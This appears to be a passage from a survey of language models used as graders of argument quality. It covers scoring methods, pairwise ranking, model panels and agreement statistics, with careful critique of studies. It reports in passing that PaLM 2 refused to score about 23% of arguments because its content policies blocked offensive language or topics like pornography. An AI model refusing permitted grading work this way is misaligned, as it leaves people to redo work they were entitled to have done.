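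Different groups of human raters also score the same arguments differently. Romberg and colleagues calculated that a model that perfectly reproduced the Dagstuhl experts' average scores for overall quality would differ from the students' averages by .69 points on average, on a scale from 1 to 3. For comparison, always answering 2 could never be off by more than 1. Tested against the crowd workers, the model would be off by .43. A claim that a grader agrees with people therefore needs to specify which people, how the researchers combined their ratings, which arguments they left out, and how well another person from the same group would have done.

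## How a language model turns an argument into a score

In the simplest kind of grader, software sends a language model one argument and the model returns a number. In other designs, the model answers a narrower question, such as which of two arguments is better, and the software calculates scores from its answers. In every design, the scores depend partly on choices people make before the model reads any argument.

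### From text to number

Suppose a newspaper wants a score for the argument that the city should make its buses free. Its software first assembles a prompt, the full text given to the model. The prompt contains the topic, the argument, a criterion such as local sufficiency, usually a definition of that criterion, and a scale, say from 1 to 3. Someone at the newspaper chose everything in the prompt except the argument.

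A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. When it gets to the score, it might give "2" a probability of 60%, "1" 30% and "3" 10%. Most graders report the most likely number, here 2, or draw one at random according to the probabilities. A grader can also average the numbers, weighted by their probabilities, which gives 1.8.

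The average keeps information that is lost when only the most likely number is used. If the model gives a second argument 10% for "1", 60% for "2" and 30% for "3", the most likely number is 2 for both arguments. But the first argument's average is 1.8 and the second's is 2.2. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that the average consistently works better. *TrustJudge* (2025) identifies this loss of information as a main reason a model's scores can contradict its choices between two texts. The newspaper can calculate the average only if the model's provider discloses the probabilities.

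The prompt may also require written reasoning before the score. The model then predicts the score from both the argument and that reasoning, and it often puts nearly all the probability on one number. This makes the model look more certain but doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* reports that leaving out the reasoning often gave better results in its tests, though this may not hold for newer models that reason at length by default.

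Some graders give their reasons after the score. Jin, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-persona Framework for Argument Quality Assessment*, trained a model to write a whole-number score from 0 to 9 and then a list of strengths and weaknesses, because this order gave better results than the reverse. Since the score comes first, the list cannot have influenced it, and a commenter who fixes every weakness on the list may not change the score.

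Finally, the software may repeat the request and combine the results. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models choose between pairs of chatbot answers, 50 times per pair. On average, 13.6% of a model's verdicts differed from its own most common verdict. A majority vote needed 11 runs to match the 50-run majority 95% of the time. Setting the temperature (which controls how much chance affects the wording) to zero reduced the variation but did not end it. The answers were deliberately close in quality, so clear-cut cases should need fewer runs. With actual arguments, Ocampo and colleagues used three runs per pair, and at most 7.75% of the labels differed between runs.

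Repeated runs show how consistent a model is only if each run generates a new reply. Anand (2026) found in *Ask Which, Not How Good* that the relay service had at first answered 99.8% of repeated requests with a stored copy of an earlier reply. Anyone who missed this would have concluded that the models were perfectly consistent.

### What the model never sees

To judge whether a premise in the bus argument is acceptable, the model has only the text and what it learned in training. The prompt contains no ridership survey, city budget or comments from other readers. The model's training may be enough to cast doubt on the claim that free buses would end traffic jams, but not to establish whether residents of this city skip trips because of the fare. The model can judge only whether that second claim sounds plausible, so an invented survey with a precise percentage might score higher than an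 honest "some residents". A developer could supply documents or let the model search the web, but someone would then have to decide which sources to trust.

Global sufficiency depends on objections, which may not appear in the prompt. A model that is given only the bus argument has to generate the objections itself, so the score depends on which ones it treats as serious. If the writer explained in an earlier comment how the city would replace the fare money, the score can't reflect that explanation. The newspaper could include the whole discussion in the prompt, but the model would then have to weigh dozens of arguments at once, and models vary widely in how they do this.

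### Direct scores and pairwise comparisons

Direct scoring takes one request per argument. A newspaper can score each comment as it arrives and hold it to a fixed standard, such as a score of at least 2 out of 3. The drawback is that each model's own preferences affect its scores.

Anand measured this with chatbots rather than arguments, but the problem is easy to transfer. Suppose a newspaper uses one model to rate its columnists, and the model slightly favours one columnist's style. Scoring more columns evens out the luck of individual columns, but not that preference. However many columns the model scores, the reliability of the ratings cannot exceed

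V₁ / (V₁ + V₂)

where V₁ is the variance that comes from differences between columnists on which graders agree, and V₂ is the variance that comes from one grader's particular preferences. For chatbots, Anand put this ceiling at .60 to .79 with a panel of nine models to draw the grader from, depending on the test questions, and at .80 to .93 with only the six current ones.

The wording of the task also affects reliability. When Anand replaced a general rubric with MT-Bench's instructions, ten-point scale and reference answers on the same questions, the number of models needed for a reliability of .8 fell from 18 to 3. Argument graders can use the clearer instructions, but an argument about, for example, bus fares rarely has a reference answer.

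When the models instead picked the better of two chatbot answers, Anand's ceiling rose to .986. Ocampo and colleagues used this method for arguments. Their prompt named one dimension of quality and allowed only three replies: "A", "B" or "Tie". As in Webis-ArgQuality-20, the Bradley–Terry model then turns the choices into strengths (*s*), using the formula

P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

Suppose a grader treats the three premises about free buses as separate arguments and compares each pair 20 times.

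| Pair | Wins | Share won by the first | Bradley–Terry with strengths 9, 3 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped trips against traffic jams | 15 to 5 | 75% | 9 / (9 + 3) = 75% |
| Traffic jams against fresh paint | 15 to 5 | 75% | 3 / (3 + 1) = 75% |
| Skipped trips against fresh paint | 18 to 2 | 90% | 9 / (9 + 1) = 90% |

Strengths of 9 for skipped trips, 3 for traffic jams and 1 for fresh paint fit these results exactly. Real results seldom fit perfectly, so software looks for the strengths that make the observed results most likely. The first two rows would have been enough to predict the third, so a grader scoring 100 comments doesn't have to compare all 4,950 pairs.

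Only the ratios between strengths are meaningful, so strengths of 90, 30 and 10 would fit equally well. An editor can therefore use the strengths to sort comments, but not to decide which are good enough to publish.

The formula also assumes that the arguments have a single order from best to worst. If skipped trips beat traffic jams 15 to 5, traffic jams beat fresh paint 15 to 5, and fresh paint beat skipped trips 15 to 5, all three would get the same strength, just as they would if every comparison were tied. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) links such inconsistent preferences to the order in which the model reads the two texts.

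Pairwise comparison can also make small differences look large. The two models in Yagubyan's study often picked a winner even though their direct scores for the two answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10 on average. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues added distracting features to the texts, and about 35% of pairwise choices flipped, compared with 9% of direct scores. So pairwise comparison may be easier to manipulate, even though its results are more repeatable.

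Whoever sets up a pairwise grader decides whether to allow ties and how to count them. Ocampo and colleagues count a tie as one win for each side. They also tried a prompt with three sample comparisons from the same topic. Two were the pairs with the largest gaps in the crowd workers' scores, and the third was a tie between arguments with nearly equal scores. The samples make the task clearer, but they also teach the model the crowd's standard before it judges anything.

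### Panels of models and panels of roles

A newspaper that doesn't want to depend on one model's preferences can ask several models and take a vote or an average. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. On the main set of 1,000 items, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Kohli estimates that independent voters with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. On two other datasets, the best single model beat the panel.

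The panel gained so little because the models tended to make the same mistakes. Kohli measures this with the formula

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

where *k* is the number of models and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of .391, the panel is worth about 2.2 independent votes. More models with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/.391, or about 2.6. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

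Argument quality has no comparable right answer, so a panel's disagreements may be worth reporting in themselves. But a newspaper shouldn't present a unanimous panel as nine separate opinions.

A cheaper kind of panel uses one model in several roles. Jin and colleagues built a system that first creates expert roles to suit the argument. In one of their examples, the argument was that outlawing cannabis violates people's right to choose what they put in their bodies. The system assigned it four roles and averaged their scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

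| Role | Score |
|---|---|
| Legal scholar | .804 |
| Public health expert | .753 |
| Sociologist | .782 |
| Economist | .712 |
| Average | .763 |

Crowd workers had given the argument .755, and a standard grader without roles gave it .815.

The roles are less independent than they look. The system learned from crowd scores in ArgQ-Rank-30k and a similar IBM corpus, which do not show what lawyers or economists think. The training target was the same crowd score for every role. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, wrote the sample roles and reasons.

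Jin and colleagues defend this by assuming that people who share a background will, on average, score an argument much as everyone else does. The Dagstuhl ratings give some reason to doubt this, since experts and students agreed less with each other than within their own groups. If the assumption holds, a separate economist adds little, although averaging several scores may still reduce random error.

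Whoever sets up a panel decides which models or roles to include and how much each one counts. Replacing the public health expert with a second legal scholar could raise the cannabis argument's score without changing its text. Jin and colleagues let the model choose the roles, but they set the number of roles and weighted them equally.

### GRASP: from attacks to a ranking

*GRASP* (Misra, Orvieto and colleagues, 2026) gives the model a much smaller task. The model reads two arguments and scores, from 0 to 1, how strongly the first attacks the second. It does this for every pair in both directions, and a fixed rule turns the scores into a ranking. The model never scores support, although the name is short for "Gradual Ranking with Attacks and Support Propagation". Instead, the program counts one argument as defending another if it attacks one of the other's attackers.

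Every argument starts with a strength of 1. The program then updates all the strengths with the rule

new strength = (1 + *β* × defence) / (1 + *α* × attack)

To get "attack", the program multiplies each incoming attack score by the attacker's current strength and adds the results. It calculates "defence" in the same way from the defenders, where a defence score is the product of the two attack scores along the path. The constants *α* and *β* set how much attacks and defences count. The program repeats the update until the strengths settle. By default, it mixes 90% of each new value with 10% of the old one to keep the process stable.

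The table below applies the attack scores from Misra and colleagues' four-argument example to the bus debate, with *α* set to 1 and *β* set to 0.5.

| Argument | Attacked by | Defended by | Final strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The city should make its buses free | 3 (score 1.0) | 4 (score 1.0) | .84 |
| 2. Drivers might vote against a parking charge | Nobody | Nobody | 1.00 |
| 3. The city cannot replace the fare money | 4 (score 1.0) | 2 (score 0.3) | .65 |
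| 4. A parking charge would replace the fare money | 2 (score 0.3) | Nobody | .77 |

Argument 1 gets a score of (1 + 0.5 × .77) / (1 + .65), or .84. The objection about fare money lowers its score, but by less than it would if it had gone unanswered.

Argument 2 ranks first only because nobody has answered it. An argument without attackers keeps its strength of 1, whether it is excellent or has just been ignored. Misra and colleagues measure what they call structural sufficiency, which is how well an argument withstands the attacks actually made in the debate. Global sufficiency also covers objections that nobody has raised yet.

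The score also depends on the constants. Suppose one argument attacks another at full strength, and a third, which nobody attacks, rebuts the attacker at full strength. With *β* at 0.5, the defended argument scores exactly 1, the same as an argument that nobody attacked. With *β* at 0.6, the default in Misra and colleagues' experiments, it scores 1.07. With the higher value, a user could raise a favourite argument's score by posting an objection to it together with a rebuttal.

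#### More agreement between models

Misra and colleagues tested GRASP on 300 debates containing 7,000 arguments, all written by language models. Six other models either ranked the arguments in each debate directly or scored the attacks for GRASP. With direct rankings, the average Kendall correlation between two models was .34 in one type of debate and .31 in the other. With GRASP, it was .62 and .63. This means that two models put about two-thirds of the argument pairs in the same order when they ranked directly, and about four-fifths when they used GRASP. When the direct-ranking prompt explained structural sufficiency, the correlations were .39 and .06, so the explanation alone did not produce GRASP's gain.

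One argument in favour of requiring warrants for police searches came between 5th and 20th in the direct rankings. With GRASP, five models put it first and the sixth put it second.

This is a gain in reliability, but it doesn't show that the GRASP rankings are better. They correlate at about −.96 with the total attack score each argument receives, so they nearly list the arguments from least to most attacked. An argument can have a low attack score because it is strong or because it has little to do with the dispute. In a debate on giving young people's votes more weight, one argument claimed that blockchain voting systems could securely handle votes of different weights. GRASP ranked it between 1st and 3rd with all six models. The models that ranked the 40 arguments directly put it between 17th and 39th, possibly because it has little bearing on whether young people should have more say.

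The models might also agree because they share mistakes, as they did on Kohli's similar task of spotting contradictions. A test on human writing is somewhat reassuring. Misra and colleagues used 12 debate pages on which editors had paired each point with a counterpoint. The models gave these counterpoints an average attack score of .76, compared with .38 for other arguments on the same page. But the editors' counterpoint had the highest attack score for only 23% of the points, though some of the other arguments may also have been good objections.

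#### No match with what people find convincing

Misra and colleagues also took 6,967 online debates in which people had voted for the more convincing side, and added up the GRASP strengths for each side. The side with the higher total won 49.3% of the time in the test set, and the correlation with the margin of victory was −.009. They conclude that withstanding attacks and convincing people are different things.

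This test is weak evidence for that claim, though the claim may well be true. The attack scores came from RoBERTa-large-MNLI, an older and much smaller model than the six in the main experiment, and they may have been poor. Other ranking rules that used the same scores also did about as well as a coin toss. The side arguing against the motion won 59% of the debates, so always picking that side would have beaten all of these rules.

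GRASP lets people inspect every attack score behind a ranking. But people still decide which arguments to include, what the prompt counts as an attack, how to calculate defence and how to treat unanswered arguments. GRASP also takes many requests. A debate with 40 arguments takes 1,560, and a comment section with 1,000 would take almost a million unless the software skipped some pairs.

### Minimal dialectical quality

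GRASP counts the objections that other people have made, while *Assessing the Minimal Dialectical Quality in Argumentation* (Rocha, Cozman and Villata, 2026) counts only those in the text itself. A text has minimal dialectical quality if it supports its main points with cogent arguments and effectively rebuts any counterarguments it contains. The grader needs no outside facts, and a reader who rejects the conclusion has less reason to dispute the score.

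One system uses specially trained models instead of prompting a chatbot. One model finds the claims and premises in an essay and identifies which ones support or attack others. Another rates the quality of those links. The system then uses formal rules to calculate the probability that the main claims hold up, and it counts the essay as good if that probability is above a threshold.

Rocha and colleagues tested the system against target scores they calculated from human ratings of student essays. In their worked example, the essay's case for its main claim scores 93 out of 100, the counterargument it raises scores 80, and its rebuttal scores 40. The table also shows the score their formula would give if the same essay treated the counterargument differently.

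| How the essay treats the counterargument | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Raises it and answers it weakly | 93 − 80 + 40 | 53% |
| Raises it and answers it with equal strength | (80 + 80 + 93) / 3 | 84% |
| Never mentions it | 93 | 93% |

Rocha and colleagues want to reward writers who anticipate objections and refute them, but in this case their formula gives the highest score to the essay that never mentions the counterargument. On global sufficiency, that essay should get the lowest score of the three.

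Relying on the text alone also means that a good defence of a false claim counts as good. One of the test sets contained 37 essays by ChatGPT that argued well for false claims. The set's creators had labelled them "Ugly", but Rocha and colleagues relabelled them "Good" because their method doesn't measure truth.

The final version of the system covers less than the definition does. It treats every supporting reason as perfect, because rating how well reasons support claims did not improve the results overall. As a result, it accepted an essay in favour of paid work for children, although human raters had rejected the essay for its weak reasons.

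When the system makes a mistake, however, a user can often find the cause. For an essay on whether punishments should be fixed, the system labeled two attacks on the main claim as support and wrongly accepted the claim. Its map of the essay shows both errors, which a single number from a direct grader would not.

People also choose the formula for the target scores and the threshold between good and bad. Rocha and colleagues use thresholds of 50% and 70%, and the essay that scored 53% is good under the first but bad under the second.

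## How model grades compare with those of experts and other people

Researchers have compared models' grades with those of argumentation experts, students, crowd workers, trained coders and an exam committee. A model can match one group but not another, and its performance can vary widely between criteria. The studies tested models ranging from GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, both from 2023, to Claude Sonnet 4.6. None is among the strongest available at the end of 2026, so the results may understate what the latest models can do.

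### An early test against experts and students

Mirzakhmedova and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 score the Dagstuhl arguments on all 15 dimensions, one dimension per prompt, and repeated each prompt at least three times. They left out GPT-4 because of its cost. They also tried two sizes of the open model Llama 2, but the smaller one gave no scores and the larger one's scores seemed random.

Each prompt came in two versions, one with the experts' definitions and one with the simplified definitions the students had used. The wording had a large effect. GPT-3.5 gave mostly middling scores with the expert definitions and more high scores with the simplified ones. PaLM 2's scores agreed almost perfectly when the same prompt was repeated, but agreement between its scores under the two wordings was only .77. Asking PaLM 2 to explain its scores also reduced the agreement between its runs, to between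 .76 and .78.

Giving a model the same definitions as a group of people did not always make its grades agree more with that group's. GPT-3.5 agreed more with the experts when given the experts' definitions and more with the students when given the students' definitions, but PaLM 2 tended to agree more with the experts whichever definitions it was given.

PaLM 2 also gave no score in about 23% of cases, mostly because its content policies blocked arguments that used offensive language or discussed topics such as pornography. A newspaper that used such a grader would still need people to judge those comments.

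On the easier arguments, where all three experts or all three students had given the same score, PaLM 2's highest agreement with people was an alpha of .71, on both appropriateness and global relevance. Agreement varied widely by model, prompt and group of raters, ranging from .06 to .71 on appropriateness.

Agreement on the full set of arguments was lower. When Mirzakhmedova and colleagues added one PaLM 2 run to the three experts' ratings, overall alpha fell from .40 to .37. Alpha is roughly the average agreement across all pairs of raters. Adding the model to the three expert pairs creates three expert-model pairs, which must average about .34 to bring alpha down to .37. PaLM 2 therefore agreed with the experts almost as much as they agreed with each other. That is a good result for a 2023 model, but it excludes the arguments PaLM 2 didn't score, and the experts' agreement was low enough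 to be a weak standard.

### Why copies of one model raise alpha

Mirzakhmedova and colleagues then added more runs of PaLM 2. With five runs, alpha rose to .50, and they concluded that language models are valuable additional annotators. But the whole rise can occur simply because runs of the same model agree with each other more than experts do. The table uses assumed agreement of .40 between two experts, .34 between an expert and the model, and .77 between two runs of the model. The last figure is about what PaLM 2 reached when it had to explain its scores.

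| PaLM 2 runs added | Pairs of experts | Pairs of an expert and the model | Pairs of model runs | Calculated average | Reported alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | .40 | .40 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | .37 | .37 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 1 | .40 | .40 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 3 | .44 | .44 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 6 | .47 | .47 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 | 10 | .50 | .50 |

The calculation matches every reported figure, although it assumes that the model's agreement with the experts never improves. Alpha rises only because a growing share of the pairs compare one PaLM 2 run with another. With enough runs, alpha would approach .77, and the experts' ratings would have little effect on it.

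The same thing happened with GPT-3.5, which matched the experts less well. One run with the simplified definitions lowered alpha from .40 to .30, but five runs raised it to .42.

Repeated runs can also distort an average. Suppose three experts give an argument a 1, and a model gives it a 3 in all five of its runs. The average of the eight ratings is 2.25, so the model's one opinion outweighs the experts' three because it is counted five times. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that repeated runs can stand in for different annotators. The figure for a single added run is the fairest, because further runs add no new judgment.

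### Cogency

Ocampo and colleagues had 12 open models repeat the 13,952 comparisons in Webis-ArgQuality-20, which were originally made by crowd workers rather than experts. The models had between 7 and 104 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The best result came from Llama-70B with three sample comparisons in the prompt. The table compares this result with that of a grader that always answers "A", the workers' most common answer.

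| Dimension | Same answer as the worker: Llama-70B | Always "A" | Reported kappa: Llama-70B | Always "A" | Spearman correlation with the workers' ranking: Llama-70B | Always "A" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical (cogency) | 53.0% | 48.3% | .493 | .442 | .479 | .153 |
| Rhetorical | 52.8% | 45.6% | .493 | .414 | .488 | .104 |
| Dialectical | 53.0% | 46.8% | .494 | .426 | .464 | .104 |

Ocampo and colleagues describe a kappa of .493 as moderate agreement, but their figures can't be ordinary Cohen's kappas. They report more than .4 for a grader that always gives the same answer, which should have a kappa of exactly 0. On the logical dimension, the workers chose "A" about 48% of the time and "B" about 40%, and called the rest ties. If Llama-70B used the three answers in those proportions, it would agree with the workers 41% of the time by chance, and 53% agreement would give a kappa of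 only about .21.

The rankings are more encouraging, because many of the disagreements over single pairs cancel out. For cogency, Llama-70B and the workers put about two-thirds of the argument pairs in the same order (a Kendall correlation of .33). But only one worker judged each pair, so the reliability of the workers' ranking is unknown. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings, .48, might be close to the best possible or far below it.

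The results for the three dimensions are almost identical. As with the Dagstuhl experts' ratings of cogency and effectiveness, this may be because the workers and the model judged each argument as a whole instead of judging each dimension separately. Comparing the model's three rankings with one another would help to test this.

Ocampo and colleagues also told the models to think through the parts of each dimension before answering. For cogency, these were acceptability, relevance and sufficiency. The instruction raised Llama-70B's Spearman correlation, averaged over the three dimensions, from .44 to .47 but lowered Qwen2.5-72B's from .47 to .44.

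Larger models usually did better, but Qwen2.5-7B reached .36 with sample comparisons, about the same as Command-R-104B without them. Mistral-22B chose the second argument too often, and its ranking correlated slightly negatively with the workers'. Its reported kappa was still as high as .38, which is another reason to rely on the rankings instead of kappa.

### Acceptability and relevance

PaLM 2's best result on relevance, .71 for global relevance, came from fewer than 100 arguments on familiar topics, such as plastic water bottles, that require no special knowledge. A premise is harder to judge when only an expert can tell whether it is true or relevant.

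In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) studied the written exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. Three models each wrote a legal judgment on the same facts. The official exam committee and GPT-4o both graded the three judgments. GPT-4o's prompt included the grading criteria and a correct legal analysis.

| Author of the judgment | Grader | Legal provisions (of 30) | Analysis of facts (of 30) | Language (of 10) | Total (of 100) |
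|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Committee | 0 | 5 | 7 | 37 |
| | GPT-4o | 28 | 27 | 8 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Committee | 0 | 8 | 7 | 30 |
| | GPT-4o | 28 | 27 | 8 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | Committee | 0 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| | GPT-4o | 28 | 25 | 8 | 85 |

To score well on legal provisions, a judgment has to cite laws that exist and apply to the case, so the criterion in effect tests acceptability and relevance. All three judgments failed this test, but GPT-4o gave each of them 28 points out of 30. Claude's judgment cited articles of law that do not exist, and GPT-4.1's relied on earlier rulings that were irrelevant or misapplied.

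GPT-4o's scores for language were close to the committee's, at least for the two better-written judgments. But it barely distinguished good work from bad. Its totals for the best and worst judgments differed by only 5 points, while the committee's differed by 29.

This test was small, with three texts and one model as grader. The committee knew that AI systems had written the texts, which may have made it stricter, although its members denied this. Such a bias could explain some of the lost points, but not the citations of articles that don't exist. The committee admitted that the judgments had looked sound at first glance, so people who read quickly might make the same mistake as GPT-4o. A newer model that could look up each law might do much better.

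### Sufficiency and answers to objections

GPT-3.5 did worst on sufficiency. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues report that it systematically disagreed with the experts on both local and global sufficiency, even when the experts were unanimous. PaLM 2 systematically disagreed with the students on global sufficiency.

This result suggests that the models graded sufficiency backwards, but a difference in strictness could also produce it. Suppose the experts give nine arguments a 1 and a tenth a 2, while the model gives the nine a 2 and the tenth a 3. The model has put the arguments in the same order as the experts, but the version of alpha that squares the differences between scores would be −.40, because each of the model's scores is one point higher than the experts' and the experts' scores hardly vary.

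Something like this may have happened with global sufficiency. The experts gave most arguments the lowest score, while GPT-3.5, when given the expert definitions, strongly favoured the middle score. A rank correlation would show whether the model still scored the better arguments higher, but the researchers report only alpha.

Liu tested a panel of newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B) on two related criteria from the Discourse Quality Index, level of justification and counterarguments, as well as on respect for groups. Each model scored the 200 House of Commons contributions five times on each dimension, and the panel's score was the median of the models' medians. Liu wrote the rubric and was also one of the two human coders (the "lead coder" in the table).

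| Dimension | Measure | The two people | Panel and lead coder | Panel and second coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level of justification | AC1 | .78 | .74 | .87 |
| | Weighted kappa | .12 | .10 | .57 |
| Respect for groups | AC1 | .94 | .89 | .93 |
| | Weighted kappa | .25 | .23 | .40 |
| Counterarguments | AC1 | .48 | .48 | .76 |
| | Weighted kappa | .05 | .10 | .17 |

The panel agreed with the lead coder almost as much as the second coder did, with gaps in AC1 of at most .05. Before seeing any scores, Liu had set a limit of .10 for treating the panel as equivalent to a human coder, and all three gaps were within it even after allowing for sampling error. The panel still met this limit when any one of the four models was left out. Agreement was no worse on speeches from 2025, which the models were less likely to have seen in training.

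The weighted kappas are much lower. Liu originally chose weighted kappa as the main measure but switched to AC1 because the scores were so lopsided. For example, about 90% of contributions got the middle score for respect. The low kappas mean the two people hardly agreed on which speeches were better or worse than usual, so the panel only had to match a weak standard.

The two coders scored counterarguments by different rules. The lead coder gave the top score for any real engagement with an opposing view, so 47.5% of the speeches received it. The second coder gave it only for explicit rebuttals, and 1% received it.

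The AC1 of .48 for these two coders also seems too high. Given how often each coder used each score, they could have agreed on at most 53.5% of the speeches. Gwet's formula for a three-point scale, with the weights Liu describes, then gives an AC1 of at most .31, and the reported kappa of .05 implies about .29. If the panel's figures contain the same error, the panel may still match the human coders, but at a much lower level of agreement than reported.

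The panel's scores for counterarguments matched those of the second, stricter coder on 67% of speeches and those of the lead coder on 45%. Liu suggests that the panel followed the rubric as written, while the rubric's author read more into it. That is plausible, but the panel also broke ties by choosing the lower score, which would have made its scoring stricter.

### How many people a model can replace

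*Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model* (Gelauff, Dindukurthi and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 with human raters. GPT-4 and eight research assistants rated 30 statements from 1 to 5 on four criteria. The statements came from the Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, where small groups discuss policy by video without a human moderator. The researchers then checked whether GPT-4's rating or the average rating of one, two or three assistants was closer to the average of the remaining assistants.

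| The statement... | GPT-4's average rating | Assistants' average rating | GPT-4 usually closer than one assistant | Than two | Than three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| includes examples or anecdotes | 2.50 | 3.14 | Yes | No | No |
| introduces new ideas | 2.93 | 3.35 | Yes | Yes | No |
| builds on earlier statements | 4.03 | 3.79 | Yes | Yes | No |
| is likely to improve the discussion | 4.10 | 3.79 | Yes | Yes | No |

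GPT-4 was more accurate than single assistants but less accurate than groups of three, because averaging removes some of the assistants' individual errors. If assistants err independently and one assistant's error has variance *σ*², the error of the average of *g* assistants has variance *σ*²/*g*. On three of the criteria, GPT-4's average squared error would therefore lie roughly between *σ*²/3 and *σ*²/2, about the same as the average of two or three assistants. For examples and anecdotes, its accuracy was between that of one assistant and that of the average of two.

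Some of GPT-4's error came from rating consistently higher or lower than the assistants did. On examples and anecdotes, its ratings averaged 0.64 points lower. Gelauff and colleagues suggest correcting for such differences, which is easy once people have rated a sample.

The study's first criterion, "justification", measures only whether the speaker gives an example, not whether the example supports the point. Someone who argued for free buses by mentioning a cousin who takes the bus could score well on it, although the example gives no reason to abolish the fare. The study therefore provides little evidence about sufficiency, and its 30 statements are too few for precise estimates on any criterion.

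In a blind test, the assistants also judged each rating together with a one-sentence justification. They scored GPT-4's ratings and justifications clearly higher than one another's. GPT-4 may have graded better, but a well-written justification can also make a doubtful score look reasonable, as the Polish committee's first impressions suggest.

Even so, replacing one or two people would save a lot of money. Gelauff and colleagues put the cost of rating a 45-minute discussion with GPT-4 at under $4. They estimate that one assistant on California's minimum wage would cost about four times as much, and three assistants about twelve times as much.

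### Overall quality

*Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera et al., 2025) compared 23 models with crowd workers as judges of 631 opening speeches, each about 600 words long. Researchers had originally collected the speeches to evaluate Project Debater, IBM's debating system. Expert debaters gave 152 of them, and computer systems produced the rest, sometimes by stringing together arguments that people had written. Fifteen workers rated each speech from 1 to 5 on how far they agreed that it was a good opening speech in support of the topic.

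To test whether a model could replace a worker, the researchers took pairs of workers who had rated at least 50 of the same speeches and swapped one of them for the model. Some models, including Qwen2.5-72B, agreed with the remaining worker more than the original partner had. This is an easier test than matching a group, as was the comparison of GPT-4 with single research assistants.

The researchers also compared each model's ranking of the speeches with the average of the 15 workers. Larger models generally did better on both tests, and those with fewer than 7 billion parameters did poorly. But o3, one of the most advanced models in the study, did worse than its reputation suggests.

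The two tests sometimes favoured different models. Llama-3.1-8B did better than the much larger Llama-3.1-70B when it replaced a worker, but worse at ranking. Sternlicht and colleagues explain that the replacement test, which uses weighted kappa, rewards a model for using the scale as people do, while the ranking test does not.

Strong models ranked the speeches much as people did but gave lower scores, especially to computer-generated ones. Qwen2.5-72B and the workers both gave the expert debaters about 4 on average. For speeches by GPT-2, a much older model, Qwen2.5-72B's average was about 1.5, almost two points below the workers'. The workers may have been too generous to weak speeches, so the model's lower scores aren't necessarily wrong, but an editor would need to check a threshold based on human scores before applying it to a model's.

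Sternlicht and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 write 152 new speeches on the same topics. Five of the best graders, from different model families, all rated these above the expert debaters' speeches. No people rated the new speeches, so it is unclear whether people would also prefer them. The experts' speeches were transcripts of recordings, while GPT-4.1's had neat paragraphs, a clear opening, three arguments and a summary. This tidier presentation may have raised their scores. One of the graders, GPT-4.1 mini, may also have favoured text from a closely related model, but this can't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama-3.3-70B also rated GPT-4.1's speeches higher.

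In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) tested five ways of instructing a model to grade. They used expert-scored argumentative essays and three sets of tasks from biology and AI safety. They measured error as the average distance between the model's score and the expert's, as a percentage of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 5, for instance, being half a point off is an error of 12.5%.

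The simplest method, a single rubric for the whole answer, worked best. It reduced the error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with the researchers' baseline graders. Splitting the rubric into separate criteria, as argumentation theory might recommend, consistently gave worse results. A single rubric may be enough if a newspaper needs only an overall score, but a writer can't learn from that score whether the problem is an irrelevant premise or a missing one.

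In a small pilot, the best single-rubric model grader was at least as close to the experts' scores as people without expertise were, and it cost less than a thousandth as much. This is good evidence that a model can replace an untrained grader on such tasks. It doesn't show that a model grades as well as an expert, because the pilot used the experts' scores as the standard and didn't test experts against it.

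### Models agree with one another more than with people

In Ocampo and colleagues' study, the two best models, Llama-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, came from different companies but produced very similar rankings. Their rankings had a Spearman correlation of .82 with each other, but .48 and .47 with those of the crowd workers. Agreement within a panel of these two models would therefore greatly overstate how well the panel matches people.

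Lindahl (2025), in *LLMs as annotators of argumentation*, found a weaker form of this pattern in a related task, marking which words in a Swedish text belong to an argument. In 30 newspaper editorials, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an alpha of .26 with each other, while the two human annotators reached .15. In nine online discussions, the two models reached .43 and eight people reached .39. But the models agreed only about as much as the people on which words in the editorials were premises, with alphas of .21 and .22 respectively.

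The two models also differed in how closely their marks agreed with people's. Adding GPT-4o to the two people who had marked the editorials lowered alpha from .15 to .03, while adding Claude left it almost unchanged, at .16.

High agreement between models could mean that they judge well and the human ratings are noisy. Suppose two models each correlate at .9 with the true quality of the arguments, the workers' ranking correlates with it at .53, and all their errors are independent. The models would then correlate at .81 with each other and .48 with the workers, almost exactly what Ocampo and colleagues found.

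The models could also agree with each other because they share biases unrelated to quality, such as a bias toward polished prose. This is a serious possibility, because the models in Kohli's panel often made the same mistakes on questions that had a right answer. To separate the two explanations, researchers could have several people judge each pair of arguments, which would show how noisy the human ranking is. If the ranking proved quite reliable, noise could not explain why the models agree so much less with people than with each other.

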